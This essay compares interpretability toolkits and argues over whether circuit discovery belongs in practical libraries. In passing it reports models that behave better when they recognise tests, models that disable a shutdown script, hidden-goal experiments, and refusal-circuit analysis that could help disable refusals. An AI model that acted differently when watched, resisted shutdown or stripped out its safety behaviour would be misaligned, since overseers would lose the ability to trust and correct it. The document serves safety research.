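Many libraries give users access to a model's activations, but far fewer search for a circuit. With TransformerLens, for example, a researcher can read the output of any attention head and replace it during a run, which is enough for every patching experiment in this report. But to apply EAP, the researcher would have to write the prompt pairs, align their tokens, calculate the edge scores, choose a cut-off and program the tests. Seth and colleagues acknowledge that users can code all of this with TransformerLens or NNsight, but complain that each user has to supply the tasks and the tests.

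CircuitKIT, which Seth and colleagues released in July 2026, can run a circuit analysis in about four lines of code that load a model, name a task, name an algorithm and request an evaluation. The table compares it with ten other toolkits.

| Toolkit | Takes in | Returns | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | A PyTorch model and an input | Attribution scores | Concept discovery and dedicated circuit methods |
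| Inseq | A text-generation model and a text | Attribution scores for the generated text | Concepts and circuits |
| Overcomplete | Activations, mainly from vision models | A dictionary of concepts | Connections between layers |
| SAELens | A model's activations | Trained SAEs | Connections between layers |
| Interpreto | A Hugging Face language model and texts | Attribution scores; labelled concepts with importance scores | Circuits |
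| TransformerLens | A language model from its catalogue | Activations that the user can read or replace | Circuit discovery, ready-made tasks and tests |
| NNsight | Most Hugging Face language models | Activations that the user can read or replace | Circuit discovery, ready-made tasks and tests |
| pyvene | A PyTorch model and an intervention | The model's behaviour under the intervention | An automatic search for circuits |
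| Auto-Circuit | A model of about GPT-2's size and a task from a fixed set | Edge scores and patching tests | Tests other than patching; tools for changing the model |
| circuit-tracer | One prompt, a model and its transcoders | An attribution graph; the effects of changing features | Transcoder training; why heads attend where they do |
| CircuitKIT | A model and a dataset, usually of prompt pairs | Component scores, test results and modified models | Labels for what components do; SAE features |

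Only Auto-Circuit, circuit-tracer and CircuitKIT come with circuit discovery. A few research groups have also published code for a single method, such as EAP-IG or the SAE-based circuits of Marks and colleagues.

The boundaries between the other groups are less clear. Poché and colleagues list pyvene among tools for evaluating concept methods, while Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues list it among tools that give access to a model's internals. Both descriptions fit, because pyvene performs interventions, which researchers can use to test a concept or look for a circuit.

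### Comparisons by the toolkits' own developers

The description of Auto-Circuit in the table comes from Seth and colleagues, who have a stake in the comparison. Their own published table lists six stable discovery algorithms, six kinds of evaluation and seven applications for CircuitKIT. Auto-Circuit has two discovery algorithms and partial support for two kinds of evaluation, and TransformerLens has zero in every column.

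The choice of columns accounts for much of this result. The six kinds of evaluation are the ones CircuitKIT offers. An "application" counts only if it can read CircuitKIT's file format for saved circuits, so the other libraries could hardly have scored above zero. The table also leaves out circuit-tracer, which can find a circuit, display it and intervene on it.

Poché and colleagues compare libraries in a similar way. The columns of their table are mostly the steps of the concept pipeline, and Interpreto's advantage is that it covers them all in one package. They credit TransformerLens and NNsight with little more than splitting a model. Yet Interpreto runs on NNsight and CircuitKIT runs on TransformerLens, so each toolkit depends on a library that does poorly in that toolkit's own comparison. The tables are useful for checking whether a particular function exists, but they are little help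 in judging which toolkit is better.

### circuit-tracer

Anthropic released circuit-tracer in May 2025. Participants in its fellowship programme led the work, together with Decode Research. The user supplies a prompt and names a model and a set of transcoders. By default, the library builds a graph that explains the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set accounts for 95% of the probability. The user can prune the graph, label and group its features in a browser, and change the features' activations to test the explanation.

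Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues used it to repeat the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B, and again found "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". They multiplied the activations of these features by −4 and raised those of the "California" features tenfold. The most likely answer changed from "Austin" (44%) to "Sacramento" (30%), though "Austin" still had a probability of 9%. Because the changes to the activations were large, the result is better evidence that the features can control the answer than that they account for all of it.

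The library doesn't train transcoders, which is the expensive part, so in practice it works on models for which somebody has already trained them. In November 2025, the available sets covered Gemma-2-2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. The project page for *circuit-tracer* 0.5.0 adds OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The Gemma 3 models require the NNsight version of the software, which is experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. (Users who want the maintainers' own release should check where the package comes from, because its publisher's repository is not the one that its citation names.)

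People without a suitable graphics card can use circuit-tracer through Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. In 2026, Neuronpedia announced a separate tool from the OpenMOSS group that includes attention in the graphs, which could help with the main gap in circuit-tracer's explanations.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues also say that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs for many prompts into one account of a task.

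### One request in Interpreto and CircuitKIT

Suppose a team wants to know why Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, refuses harmful requests, and has a spreadsheet with 334 rows that pair harmful requests with harmless ones. Seth and colleagues ran a task of this kind through CircuitKIT. The comparison with Interpreto uses a hypothetical run that follows its developers' documented steps.

In Interpreto, the team could ignore the pairing and run the usual concept pipeline on the requests at one layer. This would produce a list of labelled concepts that anyone on the team can read. One label might be "requests for dangerous instructions", and a gradient score could estimate how much that concept contributes to the first word of a refusal.

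CircuitKIT has stricter data requirements. The team has to specify which columns contain the harmful prompt, the harmless prompt and the corresponding answers. The library then fills in a template for each row and checks that both prompts have the same number of tokens, because EAP-IG subtracts their activations position by position. In the published run, the library dropped 69 of the 334 rows because they failed this check. It can also grade some datasets as green, yellow or red before the search begins, using tests such as whether the model answers correctly often enough.

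If the spreadsheet contained only harmful requests, CircuitKIT could try to create the second prompts itself, for example by replacing one named person or place with another. Seth and colleagues warn that safety-related prompts may contain nothing for these strategies to change, and recommend that users write the second version themselves. Users could instead choose one of the two algorithms that don't need pairs.

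The libraries also differ in how much of the model they cover. Interpreto's concepts describe one layer, whereas CircuitKIT scores each of the model's 364 attention heads and MLP layers and produces an interactive graph. A head's score doesn't show whether the head detects dangerous topics or promotes the word "sorry".

The circuit is also large, with 256 of the 364 components (70%) kept at the setting that Seth and colleagues used. This may be reasonable for someone who plans to delete the other 30%, but most definitions of a circuit describe a much smaller subgraph.

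Interpreto offers ConSim and a set of concept-space metrics for evaluation. None of these tests whether the model stops refusing when a concept is removed, so the team would have to program any ablations itself.

CircuitKIT does intervene, but two of its tests gave conflicting results for the refusal circuit. When the library replaced activations outside the circuit with those from harmless requests, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference in refusal between harmful and harmless requests. This was 1.71 times the score of random circuits of the same size, and rewording the prompts did not change the result. When the library instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, the score was −261%, because the remaining model leaned more towards complying with harmful requests than the full model did with harmless ones.

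The second result is a clear reason not to conclude from the first alone that a team has found the refusal mechanism and can safely remove everything else. It doesn't refute the circuit, because zero ablation has known problems.

Seth and colleagues also tried IBCircuit without the pairs. Its circuit gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model. They did not report a random circuit's result for this test, and IBCircuit's circuit again keeps 70% of the units, so it is hard to tell how much of its success comes from choosing the right ones.

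The run with pairs took 4.5 minutes and the one without took 2.7, so computing time is not much of an obstacle for a model this small. Preparing the pairs and working out what the components do would take far longer.

If the team wanted both labels and connections, it could switch to a Qwen3 model and use circuit-tracer, which would produce a graph of features for one request and one token of the refusal. The team would have to repeat this for other requests and judge for itself whether the graphs show the same mechanism.

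### What "stable" means

Seth and colleagues label six of CircuitKIT's 13 discovery algorithms "stable" and the other seven "research". The stable ones are EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC, IBCircuit, CD-T and EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG that chooses its path between the two prompts according to how the model responds. "Stable" means the developers have tested the algorithm on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. They have validated the research algorithms only on GPT-2, with the Mary and John task.

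Algorithms labeled stable do not necessarily agree with each other. The next table shows their results on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. A patching or ablation score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. The fourth column shows how many of 15 heads from the published circuit are among each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components.

| Algorithm | Patching score | Zero-ablation score | Published heads found | Time in seconds |
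|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

CD-T has the best ablation score even though none of its top 15 components is a head from the published circuit. Twelve are MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues left running when they tested their circuit, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But a user who tried only CD-T would reach a very different conclusion about which components matter than one who tried only EAP.

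ACDC's poor result is partly an artefact of the comparison. ACDC normally determines how many edges to keep, but here the library had to convert those edges into a fixed number of components. Seth and colleagues attribute the result to this conversion rather than the search. Their explanation is consistent with ACDC's better performance in the original experiments.

EAP-IG is the library's recommended default and its most widely tested algorithm. On two tasks in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, its patching scores were all above 0.9, but its ablation scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00. Such disagreements are easy to find because the library includes several algorithms, but users still have to decide how to interpret them.

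### Changing the model, and who may use the software

CircuitKIT can also use a circuit to change a model, for example by pruning it or fine-tuning only some of its parts. Seth and colleagues removed 30% of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on yes-or-no questions. The model kept 98.6% of its original accuracy when they pruned it using IBCircuit's scores, but only 57.1% with EAP-IG's, not much more than the 51.9% for random pruning. An established method that uses no circuits did best, with 102.7%. In their fine-tuning tests, parts selected using a circuit did no better on average than random ones.

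The results come from a few small models, and Seth and colleagues describe them as illustrations, not as a ranking. But they do show that the algorithm the library recommends for finding a circuit may not be the best one for deciding what to delete.

The licences differ too. Interpreto has the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. CircuitKIT's code is public under the Lexsi Labs Source Available License, which permits free use for research, evaluation, education and audits. It is not open source in the usual sense, because it forbids commercial exploitation and any use that weakens the safety behaviour of deployed models. Seth and colleagues chose these restrictions because the analysis that locates a refusal circuit could also help someone disable it. A company must buy a separate licence to build the library into a product.

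## The arguments for and against leaving circuits out

Poché and colleagues state that Interpreto will not include circuits, but they don't argue for the decision. One can reconstruct a case for it from four premises:

1. Practitioners want labelled reasons for a model's output, whereas researchers want mechanisms.
2. Circuit methods need different data and a different interface.
3. Circuit methods are costly, and researchers disagree about how to judge the results.
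4. Most practical tasks don't need a circuit.

Other researchers have argued for versions of the last two claims, but mostly about where to spend research effort rather than what to include in a library. The claim about practical tasks matters most, because if most users needed circuits, the inconvenience of providing them would be a weak reason to leave them out.

### What practitioners want to know

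The claim about users fairly describes where people start. Someone whose classifier misfiles customer complaints wants to know what the classifier responds to, in words a colleague can check against the complaints. A list of attention heads would not help them. However, there is little evidence that such people use Interpreto. Poché and colleagues cite an industrial case study on notices to pilots, but three of its four authors also worked on the library.

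People easily misread labelled reasons as causes. Suppose a classifier's "urgent" score for a complaint equals the larger of two concept activations, "angry wording" at 2.0 and "mentions a deadline" at 1.9. Activation times gradient gives "angry wording" an importance of 2.0 and "mentions a deadline" an importance of 0. A practitioner would naturally conclude that the model called the complaint urgent because of its angry wording. But removing that concept lowers the score only from 2.0 to 1.9, because the deadline activation then sets the score.

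Poché and colleagues warn against this kind of misreading in their ethical statement. They say that results depend on the method, its settings and how the library presents them, and that users should treat explanations as "diagnostic evidence rather than ground truth".

This is a good objection to a toolkit that offers scores without tests, but it doesn't show that the toolkit needs circuits. The practitioner in the example could discover the mistake by ablating each concept separately, then both together. Circuits can mislead people too. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability, and a diagram full of arrows looks at least as causal as a list of scores. The difference between users is therefore a reasonable ground for leaving circuits out, if the library helps people test their concepts. Interpreto currently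 leaves most of that testing to the user.

### Data and interfaces

Concept discovery starts from ordinary texts, while circuit discovery usually starts from matched prompts. A library that did both would therefore need two kinds of data preparation and two kinds of display, and somebody would have to maintain them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, reports that each added layer of complexity brings another setting to choose, more code and more places for bugs.

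However, the two kinds of tool have much more in common in their implementation than in their interfaces. Interpreto and circuit-tracer can both run on NNsight. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of practical uses of interpretability, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that people use the same operations, ablation and patching, both to find the component responsible for a behaviour and to steer a model. One function for overwriting activations could therefore help users test a concept, steer with it or look for a circuit.

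The data requirements of circuit and concept methods also overlap. CircuitKIT can generate the second prompt of a pair, and some of its algorithms don't need one. Some concept methods need contrasting examples. Zhang and colleagues note that probing requires labelled data and additional training, and Poché and colleagues plan to add probes to Interpreto.

This seems to me the weakest of the four premises. It explains why adding circuits would take work, but developers routinely add features that take work. Even with a better interface, though, the user of a circuit method would have to choose a behaviour before the search begins, whereas concept discovery can start with only a set of texts and a vague suspicion.

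### Cost and standards

Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic analysis requires computing and researchers' time, makes experiments more complex and slows iteration. Computing time alone doesn't distinguish circuit methods from concept methods very well. A gradient-based circuit search on a small model takes only minutes. Poché and colleagues estimate that a small concept run also takes minutes, while a large SAE can take hours.

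The human effort is harder to reduce. Barez and colleagues say that identifying and summarising the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult. If a coding agent deleted the wrong file after forty steps, for example, an engineer who wanted to trace the circuit responsible would first have to decide which of the thousands of tokens it wrote, if any, contained the mistake.

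Besides the problems with ablation and with multiple valid circuits, the standards for judging circuits are unsettled. Even Gao (2025), who wants more research on circuits, writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests anyone can think of, so researchers have to measure progress with weaker ones. Gao works on OpenAI's interpretability team but was giving his own opinion.

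But concept methods have similar problems. Retraining an SAE can change its features, and SAEs did worse than simpler methods in *AxBench*. Poché and colleagues add that labels depend heavily on the prompt given to the language model that writes them. They also say that no single method is best, so users have to try several and compare them.

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress by a standard score, the error in rebuilding activations with a given number of active features. Some designs clearly reduced this error, but the researchers later could not say what a lower error meant, how low it needed to be, or what it implied about the usefulness of SAEs. They learned far more by testing whether SAEs helped with specific tasks.

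Unsettled standards are therefore no reason to include concepts and leave out circuits. The argument that circuits take more work is better, mainly because mistakes in a concept list are quicker to find. A user can often see that a label is wrong after a few minutes of reading the examples behind it, while a wrong claim about what an attention head does may take days of experiments to uncover. For a small team, this is a sensible reason to put off adding circuits.

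### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

The best support for the claim that most tasks don't need a circuit comes from researchers who once aimed to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the Google DeepMind team had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on its priority of helping to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) goes well.

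The team measures progress with "proxy tasks", which are objective tests on current models that stand in for problems the researchers expect with future ones. For example, to prepare for models that behave differently when someone is testing them, one can try to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it. The researchers recommend starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probing, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complicated ones only if these fail.

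The team had been disappointed with the progress of ambitious interpretability work, including its own. Dictionary learning leaves errors that show no sign of going away, and self-repair makes ablation results harder to interpret. Models also increasingly use long chains of reasoning, repeated sampling and external tools, all of which a complete explanation would have to cover. It seems to the team that networks have some readable structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter. Researchers have made little progress on understanding those rules.

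Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had once hoped for much more. Introducing an interview with him, Wiblin wrote that Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". The team is more cautious in its own statement. It calls ambitious reverse engineering "one bet among several" and says that more time and investment might still make it work. It mainly argues that an additional researcher is more likely to make a difference by working on practical problems.

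This supports leaving circuits out of a practical toolkit, but it is awkward support for Interpreto because the team's criticisms also apply to SAEs. The team has found similar strengths and weaknesses in transcoders. It recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, and building a dedicated dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. A library that followed this advice would probably have added probes before offering several kinds of SAE.

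### Detecting, steering and debugging

Detection rarely requires a circuit. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same Google DeepMind team, tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed from the training data. The SAEs did worse than ordinary linear probes, even though one might expect a classifier built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. Partly because of this result, the team reduced its work on SAEs.

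Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar conclusion. SAEs at first seemed promising for finding misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods without them gave similar results. Google DeepMind's team cites some contrary evidence from a study in which SAEs seemed better for building classifiers that detect personal information, although they did worse when the data was only in English.

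None of these experiments tested circuits, but they show that researchers can build a good detector while understanding little of the model. Tracing circuits can be useful afterwards, if researchers need to know what the detector responds to, as with Palit and colleagues' reasoning probe. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that when a probe flags deceptive reasoning, researchers still need interventions to check for a false alarm and a fuller analysis to find out why the model deceives.

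The argument for leaving circuits out is even stronger for steering. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it, the rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activations that represented its awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%.

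The researchers had derived the direction from one contrastive pair of prompts. SAE features did no better, despite years of work on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's new approach, Nanda (2025) used the case to argue that a simple method can beat complex ones.

Google DeepMind's team considers the possibility that the direction also contained something related to misalignment, so subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but a circuit might help settle the question by showing what the direction affects on the way to the output. Controlling a model, though, mainly requires a direction that works. Earlier results give little reason to think a circuit would find a better one, since causal tracing barely predicted where edits to GPT-J would succeed.

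The case for using circuits in debugging is less clear-cut. Concepts were enough to debug the emotion classifier in Poché and colleagues' example, and SHIFT repaired the profession classifier without using the connections between features. Even the features may have been unnecessary, because deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well.

A circuit is more likely to help when the fault lies in the model's design. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a defence of the field, credits the discovery of induction heads with leading to better state space models, which are an alternative to transformers. A designer who knows how these heads work can ask whether another kind of network can do the same. A label such as "repeated text" would have been much less useful. However, this kind of debugging is for people who design new kinds of model, and they are not Interpreto's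 intended users.

### Why a behaviour occurs

Whether finding the reason for a behaviour requires circuits depends on what kind of reason is wanted. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes an investigation of models that resist shutdown. The researchers put a model in a computer terminal and asked it to solve a series of maths problems. It learned that requesting the next problem would cause it to be shut down before it had finished, but it could disable the shutdown script. Models sometimes did so even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

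Methods that examine a model's internals were expensive to apply to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the team began by reading its written reasoning. Gemini seemed confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, though its behavior could look like an instinct for self-preservation. When the team changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied.

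The explanation's prediction came true, and tracing a circuit would have taken longer. But the explanation may not apply to every model, because in follow-up work by the research group Palisade, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. The experiment also shows which conflict led to the behaviour but not how Gemini resolved it, and the team was lucky that the relevant reasoning was there to read.

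A model's written reasoning doesn't always explain its behavior. Learned features have helped researchers discover that models can plan ahead without saying so, for example by choosing a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it. Google DeepMind's team counts this among the successes of SAEs, but notes that the features came from cross-layer transcoders.

A concept method might have found the same feature at one layer, and steering could have shown that it affected the text. Tracing also showed how the planned word influenced the words before it. Similarly, someone could easily have labelled the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent being unable to answer, but tracing their connections showed how familiar names switch them off.

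Hidden goals should be another good reason to look inside a model, and Barez and colleagues list them among the main ones. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a secret goal and asked other teams to find it, and SAEs helped. But Google DeepMind's team points out that the investigators could search a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some of the successful methods amounted to a sophisticated text search. If a model acquired a goal by accident, there might be no such documents to find.

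The claim that simpler methods are enough is weakest when people want to know how a model arrived at something it never wrote down. Even Google DeepMind's team says that attribution graphs should be a standard tool for anyone who already has cross-layer transcoders. For everyone else, asking the model, reading its reasoning and changing the prompt are much easier ways to start.

### Whether a capability is absent

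A model that fails to write working malware on 1,000 prompts might still succeed on the next one, or after a little more training. Barez and colleagues therefore say that behavioural tests can't establish that a capability is absent, and they count verifying its absence among the tasks that most need mechanistic methods. They say the same of safety guarantees that have to hold beyond the inputs tested.

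This is an exception to the claim that simpler methods are enough, but existing circuit methods may not handle it either. ACDC and EAP look for the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour it shows, so if the model fails at the task, they have no successful behaviour to explain. An attribution graph of a failed attempt shows how the model produced that text, but gives very little evidence about what another prompt might elicit.

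To show that a capability is absent, the auditor would need to rule out every other part of the model that might supply it. A commenter on Gao's essay raised this problem for interpretability in general, saying that even a narrow question about a model can't be answered with certainty unless one can also argue that no hidden structure would overturn the answer. Current circuits leave out far too much of the model to support such an argument. Including them in a toolkit as proof of absence would encourage the false confidence that Barez and colleagues warn about.

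### The ambitious reply

Gao thinks researchers should keep trying to understand neural networks completely, although he concedes this may be impossible. His first argument is an analogy with debugging software. A programmer can print out a few values at a time and guess what is happening, or use a debugger that shows the program's state at every step. The debugger often reveals several false assumptions at once, including some the programmer hadn't noticed making. Gao expects a similar benefit from interpretability when a model's outward behaviour fits more than one explanation, for instance when it might be scheming.

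He also argues that understanding stays useful longer than a fix that merely works. AGI will probably differ a great deal from current models, and someone who doesn't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. This is a fair challenge to the Sonnet 4.5 result, because subtracting a direction helped with that model but may not help with a later one that represents tests differently.

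Work on the ambitious side has progressed too. The Mary and John circuit has 26 heads, each with 64 internal channels. Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To test a circuit, the team replaces everything outside it with averages over all the pretraining data, which is a harder test than using averages over the task's own prompts. He says a person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day.

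However, the team found these circuits in new models that it had trained to have few connections, so the comparison with GPT-2 small isn't quite fair. Gao acknowledges this and accepts that the approach can't be scaled up to the most capable models. He hopes instead for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the predecessor of GPT-2, from which researchers might learn how to build a larger one.

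One critic replied that no human could keep all the detail in a large model in mind. The critic had once hoped for at least much more reliable answers than pragmatic methods give, but self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer make this difficult in practice. If the goal is now only somewhat better answers, it is unclear how it still differs from that of the pragmatic approach.

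Another commenter defended the ambitious approach by arguing that pragmatic methods are limited. Developers who train a model until a warning signal disappears may hide the problem it detected instead of fixing it. If they understood the cause, they could correct it directly. I find this the most persuasive reason to keep working on circuits because, if it is right, simpler methods are most likely to fail on the models that matter most. But the argument depends on the ambitious research succeeding in time, and Barez and colleagues say that the link from mechanistic understanding to safer systems is still largely untested.

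Critics also worry about what happens to research when every method has to win on a practical task. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, interpretability work then carries extra burdens while competing with methods that don't have them. The methods that score well survive, and they may not be the ones that produce understanding. A commenter on Google DeepMind's statement asked how Newton or Darwin could have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. The team had anticipated this sort of objection. It agreed that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but it thinks too many researchers already prefer to do so.

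The two camps disagree less than their names suggest. Google DeepMind's team says it would welcome a complex method that demonstrably worked, and Gao wants ambitious research to have measurable goals. Barez and colleagues describe models designed to be interpretable, like those from Gao's team, as possible common ground, because they involve a practical design change aimed at complete understanding.

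Their disagreement is about research priorities and has limited consequences for a library like Interpreto. The library explains existing models, whereas the cleanest circuits come from specially trained ones. Gao guesses that his team's techniques can be extended to existing models. If he is right, circuits could become small and readable enough for practitioners to use, and leaving them out would be much harder to defend.
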